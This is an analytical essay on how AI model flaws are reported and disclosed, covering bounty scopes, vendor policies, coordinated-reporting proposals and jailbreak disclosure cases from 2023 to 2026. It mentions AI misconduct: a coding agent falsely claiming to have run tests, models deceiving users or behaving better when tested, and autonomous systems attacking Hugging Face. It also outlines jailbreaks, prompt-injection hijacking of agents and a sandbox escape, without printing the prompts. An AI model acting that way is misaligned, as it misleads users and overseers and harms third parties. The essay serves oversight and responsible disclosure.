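OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a further, verifiable effect on security. According to TechTarget, the company said that model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs". That October, Google (2023) published criteria for reports about its AI products. The criteria excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible, such as getting a model to answer a dangerous question when the answer was already online. Like Anthropic's later scale, they measure a flaw by what an attacker gains from it.

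Anthropic paid for jailbreaks, but only from selected researchers. It had been running an invitation-only programme for safety issues in its released models. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics, against safeguards it had not yet released. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in May 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The company was mainly interested in jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

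In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account bans. To qualify, a hijacking must work at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. For example, hidden text on a web page that hijacks one agent in ten wouldn't qualify, but if 1,000 agents read the page, the attacker would control about 100 of them.

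General jailbreaks are still out of scope, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The top reward is $7,500, for a serious and consistently reproducible flaw reported with clear recommendations for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's 2023 objection therefore still partly applies, and a researcher who finds a serious flaw that nobody knows how to fix will probably earn nothing from the public programme.

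OpenAI pays much more for private reports of model flaws. In July 2026, it made its temporary bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology permanent and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has a good reason to restrict this work, but its highest-paying programme for reporting model flaws also has the tightest limits on discussing them.

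A researcher can also sell a jailbreak to a third party. Mozilla's AI bounty program, 0DIN, pays for flaws in various companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards, compared with $15,000 for extracting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of the research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Companies that build models were better prepared, with 8% lacking a channel and 48% mentioning AI flaws.

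Vendors' willingness to accept a report depended heavily on how they classified the flaw. All 9 policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted those, as did only 1 of the 7 that mentioned hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. The numbers are small, and a vendor whose policy doesn't mention jailbreaks might still accept a report of one.

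Vendors rarely excluded flaws because they were unable to fix them. Piao and colleagues counted eight cases in which the vendor cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven in which it considered the behaviour normal, five in which the flaw was hard to reproduce, and four in which it thought the risk was low. Only two vendors said a patch was impossible. Yet toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of the cases involving these vendors in a public database of AI incidents. The database relies on journalists and volunteers, who may notice offensive output more readily than a quiet data leak, but the policies still leave out much of what users complain about.

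### Where a report of misaligned behaviour would go

The table compares the companies' published programmes. The Google row is based on SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* (October 2025), and the Meta row is based on Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025). The other rows are based on the companies' own pages, including Microsoft's bounty rules for its AI assistant (*Copilot Bounty Program*) and xAI's instructions for reporting flaws.

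| Company | What the public bounty pays for | What happens to jailbreaks and other model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Flaws in its code and infrastructure | Out of scope; researchers email a separate address. Hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 have their own programme |
| Google | Attacks that alter a victim's account, leak data or steal a model, up to $20,000 | Out of scope, as are alignment issues; researchers use the feedback tools in each product |
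| Microsoft (Copilot) | Flaws that affect customers' security, $250 to $30,000 | Content issues typically earn nothing, but researchers can report them as "AI derived harm". Flaws in OpenAI's model go to OpenAI |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | Out of scope |
| xAI | Security flaws, $250 to $20,000 | Researchers email the AI safety team |

Suppose an outside researcher finds that a coding agent regularly claims to have run tests when it hasn't. This is misaligned behaviour, meaning that the model acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and no attacker is involved here. The researcher would report it to Anthropic or xAI by email, and to Google, which explicitly excludes alignment issues, through a feedback form inside the product.

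A researcher reporting a model flaw to Microsoft would first have to work out whether the fault was in Copilot or in the OpenAI model behind it, which an outsider can hardly know. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty might accept the report if the researcher could show plausible and material harm. Otherwise, the researcher could use OpenAI's general form for reporting content. Meta's bounty had no obvious place for such a report in 2025.

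A feedback form is a poor way to submit months of research, because the researcher can't use it to discuss the evidence or agree on a publication date, though it may be adequate for a user who sees one bad answer. Companies that provide an email address still promise little. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but that promise appears in the rules of a bounty that excludes model behaviour. Those rules, from May 2026, also give a different address for jailbreaks from the one that Anthropic gave on its Transparency Hub in July. A researcher can't be sure that the two addresses reach the same people, though the company may well read both.

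### Secret until fixed

Publication terms matter more for model flaws than for ordinary bugs, because a promise to stay silent until a flaw is fixed may never expire. The strictest public terms are in Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on 20 November 2026. Researchers must keep a bounty submission confidential until Microsoft has fixed the flaw, so until then they can't include the work in a paper under review or a conference submission. For 30 days after the fix, they must still withhold exploit code and other details useful to attackers.

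A researcher who at any point sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix also gives up the bounty, so someone who followed Project Zero's practice of setting deadlines would earn nothing. The ban on conference submissions is a particular problem for AI research because much of it comes from academics who need to publish. Microsoft rarely pays for content issues anyway, so an academic who finds one has little reason to accept these terms.

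Anthropic's terms are friendlier. It supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but they must wait for its written confirmation, and it sets itself no deadline for giving it. It promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. It also promises to apply the policy in force when the researcher made the report, which would have helped MrBruh. It is unclear whether the duty to wait covers jailbreaks, which the programme excludes but which Anthropic still asks researchers to report by email. AMD and MrBruh disagreed over much the same question.

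OpenAI (2025) asks people who report security flaws not to publicise them while it works on a fix, and says it will then agree on a timeline with the reporter. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, so OpenAI won't give them CVE numbers, and a researcher who reports one privately doesn't get the standard public record of having found it. OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other vendors' products. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it generally doesn't take part in their bounties, and it reserves the right to depart from their reporting procedures.

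### A standard report and a clearing house

In 2025, 34 people from universities, companies and non-profit groups proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary by two of them (Longpre and Appel), argues that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the developers affected, because they don't know what to report, when or to whom. The summary gives no figures for this, but Piao and colleagues' results make it plausible.

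The paper's first proposal is a standard flaw report. It would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the developer policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the researcher would add statistics on how often it appears. This would handle unreliable behaviour better than a 50% cut-off, because the developer could weigh a rare but dangerous flaw against a common but trivial one.

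The group also wants developers to run reporting programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer investigates. Developers would promise safe harbor to anyone who followed the programme's rules.

The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who might need it, including rival developers, companies that build products on the models and government agencies. It would decide how long sensitive flaws stay secret, consider requests to extend that period, and eventually inform the public. CERT/CC, which does much of this for software, already has to turn down some good reports, and a center that accepted every kind of model flaw would presumably receive far more reports. Longpre and Appel don't explain in their summary who would pay for it.

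### FLARE-AI

Some of the same people then built a tool for sending reports to many recipients, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and groups that collect AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's security bounty form to 53 on one from MITRE, but most forms asked for little about the model beyond its name. Developers said they also needed the version, the mode and how the researcher had accessed the model, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product.

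Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and CERT/CC. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who would receive the reports wanted detail. The team compromised on a form with eight steps and six required fields, a number that can rise to 30 depending on the answers.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children, real or synthetic. If the answer to the third is yes, FLARE-AI directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The second question roughly separates jailbreaks from findings such as false claims about tests, and people who answer no to it skip the questions about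 attackers.

FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the finished report by default, so the researcher can download it without sharing it with anyone. The researcher can also select recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the system sends the report to those selected in a machine-readable format. If the report names a particular model, the system suggests recipients. Several organisations have committed to accepting reports this way.

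There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the problems these researchers noticed, such as ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster responses, which they leave to future work. They blame poor reporting channels for the many jailbreaks that people post on social media. That is probably part of the explanation, but people also post jailbreaks for fun or to build a reputation, and a better form won't change that. A form also can't make developers reply, and their failure to reply was the main complaint in the surveys of security researchers.

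### Should model flaws be private at all?

The argument for delaying publication is strongest for universal jailbreaks in areas such as biology. Anyone who can copy and paste could use a published prompt, whereas many software flaws take skill to exploit. A few weeks of secrecy may give the developer time to train a classifier to block the jailbreak. Delay also protects other companies. Longpre and Appel point out that when a flaw transfers between systems, publishing it before anyone has dealt with it exposes all of those systems.

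The delay before publication can be short for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. When the developer changes the safeguards, every user gets the change immediately, so there is no reason to allow another 30 days for people to install an update. The timing is harder to decide for models that anyone can download. The developer can't change the copies people already have, so publication could do lasting harm, but delaying it wouldn't get those copies fixed.

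Supporters of immediate publication can cite the companies' own rules. A developer that excludes a jailbreak as normal behaviour or low risk can't easily argue that the details are too dangerous to publish. Valve was in the same position in 2019, when it declined to fix a flaw that Vasily Kravets had reported and he was still forbidden to publish it. Simple jailbreaks are also easy to rediscover. The prompt that worked on both ChatGPT and Grok never explicitly asked for sexual or violent images, and other people would very likely think of it too.

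If no fix is coming, secrecy mainly protects the developer's reputation. Piao and colleagues find it worrying that AI vendors appear to be selling products they admit they can never fully fix. Customers have an interest in knowing what is wrong with those products.

The case for publication is stronger still for deception and similar behaviour, since the details are of little use to attackers. Giving the developer a few days' notice is still worthwhile, because the developer may spot a mistake in the research. A longer wait carries a risk that doesn't arise with ordinary bugs, because the developer could train the model to behave well on the researcher's exact examples without removing the general tendency. Readers who tried those examples after publication would then wrongly conclude that the problem had gone.

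A middle position is to tell every affected developer at the same time and set a date for publication. Anthropic's promise not to restrict researchers from reporting to other companies allows this, and FLARE-AI makes it less work. Developers could also pass reports to each other. Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares information about risks and in 2026 announced plans to include more outsiders. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share outside reports with competitors, so for now a researcher shouldn't count on it. Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely, as the PHP embargo showed.

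If the deadline passes and the jailbreak still works, the researcher could publish the result without the prompt, stating which models are affected, how often the jailbreak works and what kind of help it unlocks. Katie Moussouris suggested something similar for unresponsive software vendors in 2010. Releasing the prompt would make the public suffer for the developer's failure, and extending the deadline indefinitely would bring back the problem that deadlines were supposed to solve.

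Bruce Schneier's old objection applies here, because a developer can dismiss a claim that nobody else can check. A coordinator could solve this by running the prompt and confirming the result. Without a coordinator, the researcher must either ask readers to trust the claim or publish a working jailbreak.

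## 2023 to 2026: what outside AI researchers have done with their findings

In July 2023 a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a way to produce jailbreaks automatically. The jailbreaks worked on several companies' chatbots, and the team told the companies before publishing. OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks, and Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said there was "more work to be done", according to The New York Times (2023). Google pointed to protections already in its chatbot, Bard, and promised to keep improving them, but none of the three companies promised a fix in their replies.

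The team published its method in full, reasoning that any dedicated group could have found it. No public quarrel followed, probably because nobody expected a patch. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, dates Anthropic's first real success against universal jailbreaks to January 2026, when testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its defences without finding one. That was about 900 days after the team published, or ten times Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

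Another team, which included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, did set a deadline. In July 2023 it found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text memorised in training, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. It warned that blocking one attack was much easier than fixing the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised the text.

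Academics lose little by giving this sort of notice, because a paper takes months to write anyway and the developer can use that time. A researcher who could post a finding online the same afternoon gives up more by waiting. Two prominent papers show that notice can work without a bounty or a contract, though not how common it is among academics.

### Published after the vendor did nothing

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published flaws in AI products almost every day, under the title "Month of AI Bugs". Many were prompt injections against coding agents. The format came from conventional software, where H. D. Moore ran a "Month of Browser Bugs" in 2006.

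Rehberger reported flaws to vendors privately before publishing, and their responses varied. He told Microsoft about a flaw in its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, in late June and published on 12 August, the day Microsoft released a patch. He had told Cognition about flaws in its coding agent, Devin, in April. By his account, Cognition acknowledged the report but gave him no news of a fix, and he published after more than 120 days. He wanted to draw attention to the risks of AI agents, and daily posts do that better than the same posts spread over a year, but he had also given Cognition longer than Project Zero would have.

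Other vendors reply promptly that there is nothing to fix. In July 2026 the security company Armadin published a way to escape the isolated environment where Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs commands on Windows. Anthropic didn't consider this a security issue, because the attacker would already need to be able to run code on the user's computer, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026).

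Valve gave much the same reason for turning away Vasily Kravets in 2019, and later admitted it had been wrong. Anthropic's position is easier to defend, since someone who can already run code on a PC can do a lot of damage without Claude's help. Armadin might reply that office workers install Cowork without knowing what it runs, and that their employers' security staff may not be able to see inside it.

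### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

David Kuszmar found a jailbreak called Inception that worked on several companies' models. He reported it through CERT/CC, which recommends this route to people who don't want to deal with vendors alone. In April 2025, CERT/CC published Cullen's warning, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. In it, Cullen credited Kuszmar with the first jailbreak and Jacob Liddle with the second, and reported that various vendors had changed their services in response. This gave Kuszmar a public record of his work, which he would not have received from OpenAI because its policy is not to assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks.

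In July 2026 Kuszmar described his jailbreaks in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), also called for companies to slow down deployment and be more open, and for large-scale research into the safety of language models.

In December, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that a researcher had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and that Anthropic had marked those two "resolved" after he reported them. He tried Inception again in November, a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. He says the company hasn't answered his reports. The researcher is almost certainly Kuszmar, since the story links to his July article and concerns the jailbreak that CERT/CC credited to him.

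This is one man's account, and iGuRu.gr published it under the byline "newsbot", so it needs some caution. Anthropic may also have fixed the jailbreak. Companies replace their models several times a year, and training a new one can bring back a weakness the company had fixed in the old one. A software company can also reintroduce an old bug, but it can usually keep a simple test that fails if the bug returns.

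Testing for a jailbreak is less certain. If a prompt still works one time in ten after a developer changes its safeguards, there is a 12% chance that it will fail in all of 20 tries. The developer could then mark the report "resolved" in good faith, and the researcher could later show that the prompt still works. To settle the dispute, they need to compare model versions and success rates, which they can't do if one of them has stopped replying.

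The jailbreaks had produced instructions for making petrol bombs and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Anthropic may have considered some of this too widely available to matter much. That would explain giving the report a low priority, but not marking it as resolved. Kuszmar had waited, used a coordinator and received an answer, but 19 months after CERT/CC's warning he was complaining about silence, as bug hunters do in surveys.

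### The order of 12 June 2026

The most consequential report of a jailbreak so far went to the US government. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with advanced hacking abilities. Within days, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past its safeguards. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal's reporting, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, so its researchers were not typical outside researchers.

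On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more tightly restricted Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check which users were foreign nationals (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

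The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script to see when Fable 5 would stop answering, lost access at 9:59 p.m. (Willison 2026). According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The administration said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said officials had given the company only "verbal evidence". In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

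Katie Moussouris, who had argued in May that silence was worse than publication, read the government's report unpaid at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the testers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, finding and fixing bugs, and that this was "the model working as intended". Anthropic chose her, but she has spent much of her career criticising vendors, and her explanation of why defenders need this ability is convincing. It is harder to say whether the safeguards should have stopped the testers from later turning the model's output into scripts for testing the patches.

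Anthropic's response to the report seems to have mattered as much as the jailbreak. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns. Willison quotes a source close to the administration's thinking, who told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude so that officials no longer felt dismissed. Bug hunters also complain that vendors dismiss them, but unlike the government, they can't take a product off the market.

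The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. People who mention the 2026 "model bans" appear to mean this single order, which covered two models and lasted less than three weeks.

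### A jailbreak withheld to protect the model

The pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator is known for publishing jailbreaks of new models soon after their release. Pliny published a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. But in July, Pliny withheld a universal jailbreak, citing the political climate and a fear of more "model bans".

Software researchers who keep quiet out of fear usually fear consequences for themselves, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a job. Pliny's stated fear was that everyone would lose access to a model if the jailbreak were published. That fear was reasonable in July, when the government had just withdrawn two models over a jailbreak whose seriousness was disputed. But the explanation also makes Pliny look good, and outsiders can't check a jailbreak they haven't seen, though Pliny's record of publishing working jailbreaks makes the claim fairly believable.

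Keeping a universal jailbreak from the public protects people only if the developer learns about it and can act before others find it, which may not take long. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to CNAS. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 in hours, though not necessarily a universal one. It has expert staff and a powerful method of its own, so its speed doesn't show what a lone attacker could do. But it suggests that one person's silence won't keep a jailbreak secret for long.

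The June order could also have the opposite effect. Anyone who wants to slow AI companies down or hurt a competitor now knows that reporting a jailbreak to the right official can take a model offline. This is theoretical for most independent researchers, who can't reach officials as senior as the Treasury Secretary. But it gives developers a good reason to answer reports quickly, before the finder goes to someone more powerful.

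CNAS wants the government to handle such cases through a standing process. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests models, would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks and try them on other companies' models. They would judge each jailbreak by how many topics it works for, whether it keeps working in long conversations, how dangerous the answers are and how many people could use it. A jailbreak that reveals little that matters might need only a patch, while a severe one could justify restricting access.

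Such an office could have established in June whether Amazon's finding was serious, and could also have retested Inception for Kuszmar. But under CNAS's proposal, the same agencies would authorise public disclosure, so a researcher who went to them might lose control over publication, as researchers do under Belgium's law. Someone with Pliny's fears would be especially reluctant to give a jailbreak to the government that had imposed the ban. The proposal would work better for those researchers if it set a publication date and allowed anonymous reports.

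### Security firms looking for attention

Outsiders also find conventional flaws in AI companies' systems, and some of them have a business to promote. On 22 September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. This kind of intrusion is much closer than a jailbreak to the work that ordinary security bounties pay for. It was also excellent publicity for the firm, though the researchers may have had other motives too.

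Alt Security got publicity without releasing all its findings. In November 2026 the firm told Newsweek that it had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. It had publicly identified five, all of which had fixes. It had reported the others privately, and many still had no fix (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*).

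The story drew more attention because Anthropic had made its stock market debut only days before. The headline overstated Anthropic's responsibility for the flaws, which were in software that used the protocol, including some from Amazon Web Services. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

A security firm that tells a journalist dozens of unfixed flaws exist, but withholds the details, puts pressure on vendors at little risk to users. Project Zero does something similar when it announces that it has sent a report. Alt Security had a commercial reason to speak, and the vendors probably deserved some pressure, but users of the affected products learned that something was wrong without learning how to protect themselves.

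### Familiar grievances and new politics

Some of these motives resemble those of researchers who posted to Bugtraq. Rehberger published after a vendor failed to fix what he had reported, and Armadin published a finding that the vendor didn't accept as a flaw. Kuszmar complained about getting no response and about a fix that he says didn't work. The security firms wanted attention, which has motivated such firms for decades.

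Money and legal threats come up less in these cases than in the disputes over software. No researcher gave low pay as the reason for going public, perhaps because most companies offer no public bounty for a jailbreak, so researchers rarely have a promised sum to argue about. The lack of legal threats is weaker evidence, because any researcher silenced by a threat would be missing from these cases.

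Politics matters more in AI disclosure than it has in software. Kuszmar used his jailbreaks to argue that companies should slow down, while Pliny withheld one partly to keep the government from making them stop. Software researchers have had political causes too, but few of them believed that publishing a flaw might lead a government to withdraw the product, or hoped that it would slow a whole industry. A prompt reply and proper credit won't satisfy a researcher whose main objection is to how fast the company releases models.

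This section covers only nine cases, including the two papers from 2023, and they became known because somebody published, complained or told a newspaper. They can show that a motive exists but not how common it is. Amazon's researchers weren't independent, and Armadin, Hacktron and Alt Security found conventional security flaws. That leaves five cases, all about ways to make a model do or reveal something it shouldn't. None began with an outsider finding that a model deceives its users or behaves better when tested, so the cases offer little direct evidence about researchers who study misaligned behaviour.

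## 2024 to 2026: legal protection and inside access for AI evaluators

A researcher who suspects that a model deceives its users often can't study it without the developer's permission. Michael Lynn could take a Cisco router apart without Cisco's help, but most leading AI models run only on their developers' computers, and the developer can close a researcher's account.

AI researchers have asked for legal protection for anyone who tests a model in good faith, and for access inside the companies for a few trusted evaluators. By December 2026, there had been substantial progress for the trusted evaluators but little for other testers.

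### What an outside tester risks

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour usually means trying to make it misbehave, and developers' usage policies forbid many such attempts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the developer can close the tester's account or take legal action. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Longpre and Appel add that terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter people from looking for flaws.

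A ban on automatic collection is a serious obstacle to studying rare behaviour. Suppose a coding agent falsely claims to have run tests in about 1% of conversations. To measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or roughly 9,500 conversations. That is too many to type by hand, and using a script could break the terms of service even if no prompt asks for anything harmful.

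Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest research. They withheld most details to protect people's anonymity, but they did describe the case of an artist who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

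Copyright creates another risk for researchers, because they can't easily show that a model copies protected work without getting it to do so. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model ended a user's access if they used its output in intellectual property litigation. The older laws on hacking and digital locks may also apply. OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

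Most researchers are more likely to lose their accounts than to be sued, and a closed account can end other projects that use the same model. Researchers who hope to be invited into a company's access programme also have a reason not to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped researchers get into its programmes, while outsiders might never hear back.

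The paper describes researchers choosing milder topics, or sharing findings only with a few close contacts, because they weren't sure what they could safely publish. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out people the risks deterred altogether, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### The 2024 safe-harbor proposal

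Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by their independence from the developer. The developer's own staff carry out first-party evaluations, contracted researchers second-party, and people with no contract third-party. A contract normally gives a tester permission. The 2024 proposal concentrated on third-party researchers because they have only the public terms to rely on.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research that followed established rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one would protect researchers' accounts. Both would cover research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy prohibits, including jailbreaks and harmful output as well as conventional security bugs.

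Meta and Anthropic already promised to protect some security research, but they reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith, which weakened the promise. Under the proposal, the company would no longer make that decision, and researchers would be judged afterwards by their conduct. They still wouldn't be protected from criminal charges, which a company can't waive.

Protecting accounts is harder because, to a developer, a researcher's prompts look much like those of someone planning to misuse the model. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profit groups vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vouching would probably work well for academics, but independent researchers without an institution would have to rely on appeals.

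In 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. The safe harbors that existed mostly covered research into traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

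After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, although the paper found the new scope somewhat ambiguous. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised, not to sue over it, and to waive terms that conflict with it. The HackerOne safe harbor protects researchers only when they test the systems of a company that has adopted it.

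Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, noted that the larger group that proposed a disclosure center in 2025 also wanted governments to prioritize buying AI systems that outsiders have evaluated. Unlike appeals to companies' good intentions, this would give them a commercial reason to allow testing.

### The copyright exemption that failed

Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from section 1201, the ban on bypassing digital locks, for people who study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The petition was part of the copyright rulemaking that ended in October 2024, and HackerOne and a group of academics supported it.

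The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms. A company can suspend an account without relying on section 1201, and an exemption wouldn't require it to restore the account.

This reasoning seems sound, and it suggests that copyright law was never the main obstacle, much as Park and Thomas found for security researchers. But the refusal left AI researchers without the clear exemption that security researchers have had since 2015. A researcher who bypasses a real technical barrier to test a model for bias still can't be sure that doing so is legal. The next rulemaking is due in 2027.

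### Why evaluators wanted to be inside

A safe harbor protects someone who tests a model that the public can already use. It doesn't help anyone study a model before its release or check how a company trains and monitors its models.

In a post on external testing, OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. But evaluators often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. The danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring, which outsiders can't test by talking to the model.

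Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It says the behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo Research had an interest in this argument because it was hoping to become an embedded assessor (an outside evaluator with access like an employee's), but the argument is sound.

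In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators this kind of access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had started work. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

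### The agreements compared

Six METR employees are working at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

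OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate task. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that have the best-documented terms. The details come from the companies, from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave.

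| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations |
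| Company's power over the report | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor may reveal about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm what staff said | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected the conclusions |

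OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

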